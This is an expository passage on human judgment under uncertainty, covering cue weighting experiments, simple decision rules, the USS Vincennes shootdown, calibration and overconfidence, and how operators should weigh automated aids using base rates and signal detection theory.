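Without paper, the technician has to find each reading on the display, hold it in mind while recalling its weight, multiply the two, and add the result to a running total. Finding the readings takes attention, and holding them in mind takes working memory, the small store that keeps information available for a few seconds while a person uses it. Weighting and adding take both, and each additional cue requires another multiplication and addition.

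Slips in combining information can lower knowledge (G) or consistency (Rs). A technician who always skips the third reading uses the wrong weights, which lowers G. If the technician skips a different reading each time, the balance of weights may be roughly right over many cases, but the technician applies them erratically, which lowers Rs.

Howell, Lane and Holden (1988), in *Human Cognition and Information Display in C3I System Tasks*, a review of research relevant to military command systems, point out that some mental processes are nearly automatic and can run at the same time, while others take effort and must run one at a time. For example, people can take in up to about four objects at a glance but have to count larger groups, which is slower. Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, uses this limit to explain why a display that shows everything can still be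 hard to use. The operator can get the information easily but still has to combine it.

Simplifying the display does not always help. Howell and colleagues note that highlighting makes relevant items easier to pick out but adds information to the screen. Hiding details until the operator asks for them reduces clutter, but then the operator has to decide when to ask.

### Goldsberry's experiments

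*In Search of the Components of Task Induced Judgment Decrements* (Goldsberry, 1983) reports two experiments on the effects of more cues and less time. Students rated imaginary applicants for a secretarial job from their scores for skills such as typing and language proficiency. The scores were unrelated to each other, and the students had to do any arithmetic in their heads. The correct rating was a weighted sum of the scores, so the cues predicted it perfectly and environmental predictability (Re) was 1. The lens model equation therefore reduces to *r* = G·Rs, and environmental uncertainty caused none of the losses in accuracy.

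In the first experiment, 24 psychology students rated 80 applicants in each of three sessions, using three, four or five scores per applicant. Half the students learned the exact weights of the scores and how to use them, while the other half learned only the scores' order of importance.

| | 3 cues | 4 cues | 5 cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Knowledge, G | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
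| Consistency, Rs | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Ratings within 0.2 cm of the correct point on the scale | 54% | 39% | 38% |

Knowing the exact weights did not improve achievement, which averaged 0.80 with them and 0.83 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Increasing the number of cues from three to five reduced knowledge by 13% and consistency by 5%. Differences in consistency still explained more of the overall variation in achievement (48%) than differences in knowledge did (35%), but that variation also includes differences between students.

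The students weighted the five scores less accurately than they could have. The correct weights were 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If all the scores vary equally, simply adding them gives a total that correlates 1/(√5 × √0.22) = 0.95 with the correct rating. Weighting the three most important scores correctly and ignoring the other two would give a correlation of 0.88. The students' knowledge was only 0.84, which suggests that many of them ignored some of the scores altogether.

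In the second experiment, 48 students always had four scores, but only 15, 10 or 5 seconds for each applicant. Each of four groups had a different set of weights, ranging from four equal weights to four different ones. The table averages the results over the groups.

| | 15 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Knowledge, G | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
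| Consistency, Rs | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Ratings within 0.2 cm of the correct point on the scale | 61% | 58% | 47% |

This time knowledge hardly changed, and almost all the loss was in consistency. The students still gave the scores about the right weights on average, but made more errors with individual applicants. The group with four equal weights lost the most consistency, which fell from 0.96 to 0.85. This was surprising because equal weights are supposedly the easiest rule to apply, though adding the scores still takes time.

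Goldsberry suggests that dividing the judgment into smaller parts may help when there are too many cues, and that bootstrapping may be better when there is too little time, because it removes inconsistency. A model of the students who had 5 seconds would have an achievement of about 0.97, compared with their own 0.86. A model of the students with five cues would reach only 0.84, because it would copy their poor weighting of the cues.

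The results also suggest testing whether cues added to a display raise environmental predictability enough to maintain achievement. The students' share of achievement fell from 0.91 with three cues to 0.74 with five. If operators' share fell as much, environmental predictability would have to rise by 23%, for example from 0.70 to 0.86, to keep achievement the same.

But these were students rating job applicants, with no experience of the task and little at stake. Operators who use the same cues every day may lose less. Even within Goldsberry's work, achievement on the same four-cue task was 0.79 in the first experiment and 0.86 in the second, perhaps because the number of cues no longer varied. Karelaia and Hogarth's comparison of experts with novices suggests that practice may improve consistency more than it improves knowledge.

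### Cognitive continuum theory

Goldsberry designed the experiments around a theory that Kenneth Hammond proposed in 1980. According to cognitive continuum theory, people judge by intuition, by analysis, or by some mixture of the two, and the features of the task push them towards one end or the other. Analysis means following explicit rules, while intuition relies on quicker rules of thumb. Hammond divided the features into three groups:

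| | Encourages intuition | Encourages analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of structure | Five or more cues, shown together; equal weights | Two to four cues, met one after another; unequal weights |
| Ambiguity of content | No rule available for combining the cues; unfamiliar subject | Rule available; familiar subject |
| Form of presentation | Little time | Unlimited time |

Goldsberry interprets the results as supporting several of the theory's predictions. On this account, students with many cues fell back on intuition and simplified the weights, so their knowledge suffered. Students with little time kept trying to analyse but were less consistent because they could not finish the calculations.

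The second explanation does not fit the theory well. Hammond lists a short time limit among the conditions that encourage intuition, so students with only 5 seconds should have been the first to give up analysis. The theory also implies that giving people an explicit rule should make them more analytic, yet the exact weights in the first experiment made no difference to any measure. Goldsberry suggests several reasons, including that the weights were an extra burden and that students reduced them to an order of importance. These are plausible, but Goldsberry proposed them after seeing the results.

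Goldsberry concedes that nobody can work out in advance where a task lies on the continuum, which makes the theory hard to test rigorously. Almost any theory would predict that people do worse with more to calculate or less time. The experiments show that the two kinds of pressure cause different kinds of error, but Goldsberry inferred how students thought from their ratings, so the results don't establish that students moved from one way of thinking to another.

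### Seven cues of differing precision

In *Effective integration of serially presented cues*, Juni, Gureckis and Maloney (2012) studied people who, unlike Goldsberry's students, had to discover how informative each cue was. Observers estimated a hidden location from seven cues that appeared one at a time in rapid succession. Each cue came from a normal distribution centred on the location, but some distributions were much narrower than others. The most precise cue came first on one day and last on another.

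The precision of a cue is 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of its errors. The most accurate estimate is a weighted average in which each cue's weight is its share of the total precision:

*w*ᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ₇²).

The observers in Juni and colleagues' study used more than one cue and correctly gave more weight to the precise ones. But even after several hundred trials with feedback, their weights were not the best possible, which cost them on average 16% of their possible winnings. This loss is in addition to the unavoidable loss from noise, because the study compared them with an ideal observer who sees the same noisy cues.

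Imperfect weights sometimes add little error. *Suboptimal visual cues integration in location estimation paradigm* reports an experiment with only two cues, with standard deviations of 2 and 8 degrees. By the same formula, the better cue should get 94% of the weight. Participants gave it 88%. If the other cue got the remaining 12%, the cues' errors would give the estimate a standard deviation of 2.00 degrees, compared with 1.94 for the best weights. Equal weights would raise it to 4.1 degrees. Ignoring the worse cue completely would also give 2.00 degrees, with much less effort.

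### When simple rules do as well

One reply to pessimism about human limits is that people who cannot combine many cues may not need to, if ignoring information makes little difference to their accuracy. The best-known simple rule for choosing between two options is take-the-best. Todd (2005) explains in *How much information do we need?* that this rule checks cues in order of validity, meaning how often each one points to the right choice, and stops at the first cue that distinguishes the options. An air traffic controller deciding which of two pairs of aircraft to deal with first might check whether only one pair is at the same altitude, and look at their speeds only if that doesn't settle it.

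Todd describes a comparison of four rules in 20 environments, with tasks such as judging which of two cities has more homelessness. The researchers set each rule's weights or cue order using half the data, then tested the rule on the other half.

| Rule | Correct on the original data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% |
| Linear regression | 77% | 68% |
| Equal weights for all cues | 73% | 69% |
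| One cue at a time, in random order | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the original sample best but lost the most accuracy on new data, because some of its precise weights reflected chance patterns in that sample. Take-the-best has less to estimate, so it is less prone to this error, which is called overfitting.

However, the rule beat regression only when the researchers reduced every numerical cue to "high" or "low", which discards information that regression could have used. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) reports that both methods scored 76% with the full numbers. Matching regression is still impressive for a rule that bases its decision on one cue.

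Take-the-best has a clearer advantage when experience is scarce. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested nine methods in 19 of these environments after training them on between two and ten objects, such as cities. Take-the-best with the full numbers was the most accurate at every sample size from three to ten, and with seven objects it was right 74% of the time. Such small samples seldom revealed the correct order of the cues, but this mattered little. Knowing each cue's direction, such as whether high unemployment goes with more or less homelessness, was more important, and even a sample of ten gave the right direction about 80% of the time. This partly answers critics who say that take-the-best looks simple only if the work of ordering the cues is ignored.

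Whether take-the-best agrees with full weighting also depends on the cue weights. Suppose four yes-or-no cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones, so the later cues can never outweigh the first one that distinguishes the options, and the two methods always agree. If the weights are nearly equal, several lesser cues can outweigh the first, and stopping early loses information.

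Goldsberry's weights illustrate the difference. The table compares the students with someone who applies one of two simple rules without mistakes, again assuming that all the scores vary equally.

| Achievement | 3 cues | 4 cues | 5 cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the first experiment | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Most important score alone | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| All scores, equally weighted | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

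With four cues, the typing score had a weight of 0.5 and no other score had a weight above 0.2. Using the typing score alone would have worked better than the average student's judgment. With five cues, the weights were more even, and using typing alone would have worked worse than the students' own approach.

Take-the-best can therefore match or beat full weighting when one cue is much more important than the rest, or when there is too little experience to estimate the weights well. It also suits people who have no time to combine the cues. But it only chooses between options, so an operator who needs to estimate a vessel's range or the probability of a conflict needs another method.

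People sometimes decide using only some of the available information, though how often varies greatly. In studies where all the information was on view, Pachur found that between 0% and 81% of participants did so. In Pachur's two experiments, more people did so with eight cues than with four, and those who tried to combine all eight were slow and made many errors. An earlier study that Pachur cites examined how airport customs officers chose which passengers to search. For almost two thirds of them, take-the-best, which bases each decision on a single cue, described their choices better than a rule that combined all the cues. This result doesn't show whether they chose well.

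### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner carrying some 290 people, over the Persian Gulf. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with recordings of the ship's data, which helps to separate the uncertainty in the situation from the crew's errors.

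The crew had about seven minutes between the first radar contact and the decision to fire, and the captain knew of the possible threat for only about four of them. The ship was also fighting several small Iranian boats. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship heeled over as it turned sharply at 30 knots to aim the other.

Much of the evidence was ambiguous. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield that airlines shared with the military, and Iran had recently moved F-14s there. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. The ship's radar system, Aegis, could track an aircraft but not identify its type. Early in the flight, the ship picked up an identification code that Iranian F-14s used. Investigators could not establish its source but thought it might have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

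The crew could have resolved some of this ambiguity. The military code appeared only briefly, while the airliner kept transmitting a civilian one. *The Fog of War*, an official Navy history (Cox, 2018), reports that the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, concluded that the aircraft was civilian. It was climbing steadily and emitting none of an F-14's electronic signals. But he assumed that the Vincennes had better information than he did and did not pass on his view.

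The altitude data were clear. The airliner climbed throughout its flight and was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit it. The ship's radar recorded its altitude correctly and the consoles displayed it, but the sailor relaying information about aircraft reported that the airliner was descending. The officer advising the captain on air defence repeated this report without checking the console in front of him. The captain had set the large screens he was watching to follow the boats, and they could not show altitude in real time.

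A Navy medical team suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way may reject information that doesn't fit and misread the display. In Cox's explanation, the captain asked about the aircraft by a track number that the computer had since reassigned to an American jet, which really was descending. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines the same possibility. If Cox is right, the crew had an accurate report but matched it to the wrong aircraft. In either case, the ship had the correct altitude of Flight 655.

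Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since the captain had only 20 to 30 seconds between the first such report and his decision, and many other signs pointed to an attack. Crowe nevertheless recommended looking at ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Such a display might have prevented the altitude error, but it would not have explained the military code or the airliner's silence.

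## Judging how uncertain a judgment is

In the earlier example, two aircraft should pass 4 miles apart in 12 minutes. The controller may misjudge this separation, which is the most likely state. The controller may also misjudge the spread of possible states, which has a standard deviation of 3.16 miles, or the chance that his or her own answer, "conflict", is right, which is 62%.

A controller can correctly predict a separation of 4 miles and still be overconfident. If the controller thinks the standard deviation is half its real size, they will put the probability of conflict at 74%. If the predicted separation is 6 miles, they will be 74% sure that there will be no conflict. The correct figure in both cases is 62%.

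The chance of being right also depends on the controller's own errors. Suppose the controller works out the 4 miles mentally, which adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 miles. The total standard deviation rises to 4.4 miles, and the answer "conflict" is right only about 57% of the time.

Psychologists use the word "overconfidence" for several errors. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, distinguish overestimating one's performance, overrating it relative to other people's, and being too sure that one knows the truth. They found that older people were more certain that they knew the truth, but only when asked in some ways, and found little evidence that they overrated their performance more than younger people did.

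### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If an operator's confidence is well calibrated, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. To measure it, a researcher collects many judgments, groups them by stated confidence and counts the correct ones. Here are invented results for a controller who judged whether each of 200 pairs of aircraft would conflict:

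| Stated confidence | Judgments | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 29 | 58% |
| 70% | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 90% | 50 | 38 | 76% |

The controller's confidence averages 75%, but only 67% of the answers are correct, so the controller is overconfident by 8 percentage points. The gap is largest when the controller is most confident. With 50 judgments in a group, chance alone can easily shift the share correct by 6 points, so the 2-point gap between 60% confidence and 58% correct is not evidence of overconfidence, while the 14-point gap between 90% confidence and 76% correct is probably real.

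A controller who said "67%" every time would be perfectly calibrated over these 200 cases, but would give no hint of which answers to double-check. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of (*c* − *o*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *o* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and always saying "50%" scores 0.25.

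The controller in the table scores 0.225, slightly worse than the 0.221 it would have scored by saying "67%" every time. The controller's confidence separates better answers from worse ones, but its overconfidence more than cancels this advantage. Stating the actual share of correct answers in each group would have scored 0.217.

People are often wrong even when they feel completely certain. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments from 1977 in which people answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. When they were absolutely sure, they were right only 70 to 85% of the time. Such figures depend partly on the choice of questions, because a researcher who picks unusually misleading ones can make well-calibrated people look overconfident.

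### The horse-race handicappers

Operators who feel unsure often look for more information. *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973) reported how additional information affected eight experienced handicappers, who predict horse races from records of past performance. Richards Heuer describes the procedure in the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter for intelligence analysts. From a list of 88 items, such as the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry, each handicapper chose the 5 he would most want to know, and then the top 10, 20 and 40. He then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 real but disguised races four times, with more of his chosen items each time, and stated his confidence.

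| Items of information | Winners predicted correctly | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 40 | 17% | over 30% |

Accuracy was the same with 20 items. Each race had ten horses, so guessing would have picked 10% of the winners. The first five items were therefore useful, and with only those five the handicappers knew fairly well how accurate they were. The remaining 35 made all eight handicappers more confident but, on average, no more accurate. With more information, three became less accurate, two improved and three stayed the same.

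Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time, and they changed their rankings more when they had more items of information. Goldsberry's students were also less consistent when they had more cues. The extra items may have contained useful information that the handicappers lost by judging inconsistently.

Eight people and 40 races are too few to rule out a small gain in accuracy. The handicappers always started with the least information and got more each time, so some of the added confidence may have come from thinking about a race for the fourth time. They had also put their favourite items first, so the later ones were less useful.

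Other studies have also found that additional information raises people's confidence more than their accuracy. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists a case file in four parts and asked them the same 25 questions about the person after each part. After the first part they answered 26% of the questions correctly and expected to have answered 33% correctly. By the end their confidence had risen strongly, but their accuracy had hardly risen at all. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie found the same pattern in three studies, one of them with college football experts, reported in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (2008). They suggest that people do not allow for the mental limits that keep them from using additional information well.

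Extra information can do harm. In a betting experiment reported in *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007), basketball fans earned less money when they knew the teams' names, but still believed the names helped.

Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, asked people for a range that should contain an unknown quantity 90% of the time. The ranges were too narrow, as in earlier studies, but more information reduced this overconfidence because people predicted more accurately and gave wider ranges. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, found that open-minded thinkers collected more information before making an estimate, and that people who collected more did better.

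These results are compatible if the kind of information matters more than the amount. According to the CIA chapter, accuracy depends on knowing which variables are key and having correct values for them. Further details hardly affect accuracy, but they increase confidence because so much material seems to support the conclusion. A new wind forecast would improve a controller's prediction of a conflict, but the names of the airlines would not.

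People also have a poor idea of what their judgments are based on. The chapter describes a study in which stock-market analysts predicted the prices of 50 securities and then explained how they had weighted the information. Regressions fitted to analysts' predictions describe their decisions better than the analysts do. Experts typically rely on a few major variables and overestimate the influence of the minor ones. A handicapper with 40 items of information may therefore feel that he has used them all when he has used only a few.

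### Predicting where a moving object will be

A crew searching for a missing aircraft needs to know the most likely crash site and how far from it to search. *Model of variability estimation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2019) reviews a series of experiments at Colorado State University on how well people judge this kind of spread.

In an early experiment in the series, 83 students saw an object's starting point on a map and one possible position a little later. They marked where they thought the object would end up, and then saw where it did. They repeated this 20 times for each pattern of movement. The object's direction and speed varied randomly from trial to trial around fixed averages. The students then saw circles at various places on the map and estimated the probability that the object would end up inside each one.

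The students learned the average path well. Someone who always chose the average end point would have missed by 73 pixels on average, and by the last trials the students' performance was 82% as good as that. They were worse at judging the spread. For circles near the centre of the distribution, they put the probability of the path ending inside at 40% when it was 32%. If the end points scatter equally in all directions, this corresponds to imagining a standard deviation 13% too small.

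In a second experiment, 59 students predicted paths that curved, accelerated or did both. They estimated the probability for the central circle at 44%, but it was actually 12%. By the same calculation, the standard deviation they imagined was less than half the real one.

Skill at predicting the average path was almost unrelated to skill at judging the spread, with correlations of 0.07 and −0.10 in the two experiments. An instructor therefore can't assume that a trainee who predicts positions well also knows how far off those predictions may be. The students could have learned the spread from the size of their errors, which the screen showed after every prediction, but they mostly did not.

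It is less clear that the students imagined the end points as too tightly clustered. Someone who did would assign too much probability to the centre and too little to the edges, but these students overestimated the probability at the edges as well. If they had covered the whole map with separate circles, their estimates would have added up to far more than 100%. Part of the error may therefore come from converting an impression into a number. Asking another 20 students how many times out of 100 the object would end up in the circle did not help. They overestimated the figure for the centre by 12 points.

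Wickens and colleagues report that people in their laboratory underestimated the spread of end points less when they adjusted the size of a circle to hold a given share of them. In an experiment by other researchers with company earnings, by contrast, people underestimated the spread most consistently when they adjusted a range.

People sometimes underestimate variability and sometimes overestimate it. They judged the spread of numbers better than the spread of positions, and in one study they overestimated the variation in the angles of nine lines by 50%. Wickens and colleagues suggest that memory explains much of the difference. People who can recall only the last few cases will probably miss the rare extremes, so the cases they remember will look more alike than the full set. Wickens and colleagues also warn against generalizing from experiments with only one level of variability, because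 a person who barely notices differences in spread may overestimate a small spread and underestimate a large one.

The group tried several remedies. Herdener, Wickens and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Does Not Improve Impaired Understanding Of Variability In Spatial Prediction*, used instructions and changes to the task to direct people's attention to variability, but this did not improve their understanding of it. Pugh, Wickens and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Visualization on Spatial Trajectory Prediction under Uncertainty*, tested a shaded "cone of uncertainty", like those on hurricane maps. Wickens and colleagues see some evidence in their review that visualizations and paying people for accurate estimates help. Clegg, in *Research*, an overview of the laboratory's work, reports that making an automated aid more transparent did not help, although one might expect it to.

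### How small risks accumulate

An operator can judge each risk correctly and still misjudge what repeated exposure adds up to. If an event has probability *p* on each of *n* independent occasions, the probability that it happens at least once is

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an event has a 5% chance of happening at each exposure, the chance of avoiding it each time is 95%. The chance of avoiding it ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the chance of at least one event is 40%. After twenty exposures, it is 64%.

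If each exposure carries a 5% risk, people who add the risks get 50% for ten exposures, which is too high. Others think only of the next exposure and still estimate 5%, and each safe outcome may encourage them to do so. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT) on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision* (Parmar and Thomas, 2020) cites research showing that people often rely on such shortcuts. It also cites evidence that people understand cumulative risk better when it is expressed as the chance that something happens at least once than as the chance that it never happens.

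The formula works only if the occasions are independent. If ten exposures to a 5% risk all depend on the same storm, they may all turn out the same way, and the total risk may be as low as 5%. If no two of the bad outcomes can occur together, the total risk is 50%. A pilot flying past several storm cells faces risks that are linked in complicated ways, because the same winds move the cells. Parmar and Thomas therefore argue that a computer should calculate the risk for the whole route.

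### A display of cumulative weather risk

To test the idea, Parmar and Thomas gave students a simplified version of a pilot's task. The students saw radar images of severe storms and judged whether an aircraft would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather during the next 45 minutes. On some trials they judged one route, and on others they chose between two. After each decision they rated their confidence. One group saw only the radar images. Three other groups also saw a probability of meeting hazardous weather somewhere along the route, which was more accurate for some groups than for others. The analysis covered 324 students.

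| Information | Tool's Brier score | Students' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Radar only | – | 0.24 |
| Radar and a tool about as accurate as current forecasting | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Radar and a tool that may be possible in the near future | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Radar and a tool that would need major technical advances | 0.04 | 0.14 |

With radar alone, the students scored hardly better than someone who said "50%" every time. The tools improved their decisions and their calibration, but the version closest to current forecasting improved their Brier score by only 0.02. All three groups did worse than the tool they used. They could have matched its score by adopting its probabilities, but they gave some weight to their own, less accurate impressions.

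The students learned from experience. After 20 practice trials with feedback, the Brier score of the group with the best tool improved from 0.18 to 0.12. But within each storm, every group's decisions got worse over four successive judgments. Parmar and Thomas attribute this to the opening sequence of radar images, which showed the storm's movement but became increasingly out of date.

Parmar and Thomas generated the tools' probabilities artificially. They knew how each storm had developed and set the probabilities to produce the accuracy they wanted, regardless of how the storm looked. By their description, the best tool showed on average about 80% for routes that met hazardous weather and 20% for those that did not. With a Brier score of 0.04, it can hardly ever have been on the wrong side of 50%. A figure of 80% therefore meant that hazardous weather was almost certain, so the tool itself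 was underconfident. Students who noticed this could have done better than the tool.

The results show that people can use a single number for cumulative risk. A real forecast might help pilots by a different amount, because they know more about weather than students do and can change altitude or turn back.

### Comparing one's own accuracy with an aid's

An operator deciding whether to rely on an aid has to compare the aid's chance of being right with their own chance without it. Suppose the controller from the calibration table gets an aid that is right in 77% of cases, regardless of how sure the controller feels, and that the controller knows this figure.

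The controller should follow the aid every time, because the aid is right 77% of the time and even the controller's answers given with 90% confidence are right only 76% of the time. This would produce 154 correct answers in 200 cases, compared with 134 without the aid. But the controller doesn't know the 76% figure, and so compares the aid's accuracy with his or her own confidence. In the 100 cases where that confidence is 80% or 90%, the controller rejects the aid and gets 73 right. In the other 100, the controller follows the aid and gets 77 right, for a total of 150. Overconfidence has reduced the aid's benefit by a fifth, even though the controller knew exactly how accurate the aid was. An operator who always felt 90% sure would get no benefit, while an underconfident operator might follow an aid that was worse than his or her own judgment.

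*The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) reports three experiments on this problem, using an equation that was also right 77% of the time. Participants used five cues to decide whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could look at the equation's answer. Sieck and Arkes concluded that overconfidence is hard to correct and contributes to people's neglect of such aids. Clegg likewise reports that people making a series of linked decisions tended to ignore advice that was more reliable than their own judgment. Clegg's finding fits the overconfidence explanation, though people may also reject an aid for other reasons, such as wanting to stay in control.

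Operators could learn how accurate their judgments are by keeping a record like the calibration table, but they would need to find out what happened in each case. A controller often cannot do this, because once one of the aircraft has turned, nobody can observe whether the original paths would have led to a conflict.

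## When an uncertain automated estimate deserves reliance

The controller with the 77% aid should have followed it every time, because even the controller's most confident answers were right slightly less often. The reasoning is common: the aid is more accurate than the operator on average, so the operator should follow it. It worked there because the example ruled out several complications. In general it needs four assumptions:

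- The average holds in the environment where the operator works.
- A miss and a false alarm cost the same.
- The average holds for the case at hand.
- The operator has nothing to add to the aid's answer.

Suppose an aid at an airport marks X-ray images of bags that seem to contain a prohibited item. In a test where half the bags contain an item, it marks 93% of those bags and 7% of the others. A screener working alone picks out 84% of the bags with an item and wrongly picks out 16% of the others. The aid is right 93% of the time and the screener 84%, so the argument implies that the screener should follow the aid.

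### Reliability and predictive value

The 93% is the aid's reliability, the share of cases in which it is correct over a stated set of cases. A screener looking at a marked bag needs to know the mark's predictive value, which is the probability that a marked bag really contains an item. If *p* is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(item, given a mark) = *p*H / (*p*H + (1 − *p*)F).

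The table applies this to 10,000 bags in the test and 10,000 at a checkpoint where 2% of bags contain an item.

| | Test: half contain an item | Checkpoint: 2% contain an item |
|---|---|---|
| Marked, item present | 4,650 | 186 |
| Marked, no item | 350 | 686 |
| Unmarked, item present | 350 | 14 |
| Unmarked, no item | 4,650 | 9,114 |
| Reliability | 93% | 93% |
| Predictive value of a mark | 93% | 21% |
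| Predictive value of no mark | 93% | 99.8% |

The aid is equally reliable in both places, but at the checkpoint almost four out of five marks are false. The absence of a mark, however, is more trustworthy there than in the test.

Even excellent detectors have this problem when the event is rare. In *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), edited by Scerbo and Mouloua, Raja Parasuraman and Peter Hancock work through the example of collision warnings for cars. Their hypothetical detector has a hit rate of 99.23% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. If 1 in 1,000 of the traffic events it assesses would lead to a collision, only 1 warning in 6 is true. If 1 in 10,000 would, only 1 warning in 50 is true. Their realistic base rate, estimated from traffic on a highway in Albuquerque, is 173 crashes for every million times the vehicle in front stops. At that rate, even a detector with a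 hit rate of 99.99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would give only about two true warnings out of three.

The hit and false-alarm rates can also change between environments, for instance if real bags are more cluttered than the test bags. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, note that AI models change constantly and that people use them for unprecedented tasks. A published reliability figure may therefore describe an older version of the aid doing a different task.

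### How well people use base rates

Operators who know the base rate may still give it too little weight. In a well-known problem, 15% of a city's taxis are blue and the rest are green. A witness says that a blue taxi caused a hit-and-run accident, and a court finds that the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time in such conditions. According to *Why Does Rubin's Vase Differ Radically From Optical Illusions?*, most people put the probability that the taxi was blue at 80%. The correct answer is

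0.15 × 0.80 / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 41%.

The witness corresponds to an automated aid. When asked for a predictive value, people give the witness's reliability instead. Professionals make similar mistakes. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* cites studies in which diagnosticians gave too little weight to known rates of disease.

Jonathan Koehler's literature review, *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (1996), disputed the usual conclusion from such findings. It found that people almost always use base rates, but how much they use them depends on the structure of the task and how it represents the information. People use base rates more when they have learned them implicitly. In the taxi problem, they also use the base rate more when it has a causal link to the accident, for example when it describes how often each company's taxis crash. A reply, *Throwing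 out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), called Koehler's critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' rule as a standard.

The two sides partly describe the same results in different ways. Somebody who answers 60% to the taxi problem has used the base rate, but not enough. An average of 60% could also come from a group in which some people used only the base rate and others used only the witness's testimony.

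More recent studies suggest that base-rate neglect is only part of the problem. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* examined how radiologists interpret software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. A statistical model of their answers that included the base rate differed significantly from one that left it out, so the radiologists cannot have ignored it completely. The "inverse fallacy", confusing the probability of a mark given disease with the probability of disease given a mark, did not fully explain their errors either. In the experiments in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases*, factors such as the base rate and the false-alarm rate together explained about 30 to 45% of the variation in people's estimates, but no single factor accounted for the estimates.

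On Koehler's account, a screener who has handled thousands of harmless bags should use the base rate better than a student who reads it in a word problem. But to work out the 21%, the screener has to combine the knowledge that items are rare with the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, and people do this poorly even when given all the numbers.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

An aid's errors depend partly on how readily it gives an alarm. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from the ability to tell bags that contain an item from bags that don't. It assumes that every bag gives the judge, whether person or machine, some evidence that an item is present. Bags with an item give more evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence the judge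 requires before answering "yes".

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, use the standard formulas, which assume normal distributions with equal spread:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

*c* = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so z(0.93) is 1.48 and z(0.07) is −1.48. The aid's d′ is 2.95, or about 3, and the screener's is about 2. A judge who guesses has a d′ of 0. The position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two averages is *c*. It is 0, or neutral, for both the aid and the screener.

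Another measure of the criterion, β, is a ratio. It compares how likely the evidence at the criterion is when an item is present with how likely it is when there is none. A neutral criterion has a β of 1. To make the fewest errors, a judge should set

β = (1 − *p*)/*p*,

which is 1 when half the bags contain an item and 49 when 2% do. The table shows what the stricter criterion would do to the aid at the checkpoint.

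| | Neutral, β = 1 | Strict, β = 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 93% | 56% |
| False-alarm rate | 7% | 0.3% |
| Predictive value of a mark | 21% | 82% |
| Reliability | 93% | 98.9% |

The aid distinguishes the two kinds of bag equally well at both settings. At the strict setting, a mark is believable, but the aid misses 44% of the items. A strict setting causes fewer misses with Parasuraman and Hancock's collision detector, which has a d′ of 5. They calculate that β must be at least 181 for 80% of its warnings to be true when 1 event in 1,000 is dangerous. The detector's hit rate would then fall from 99% to about 93%.

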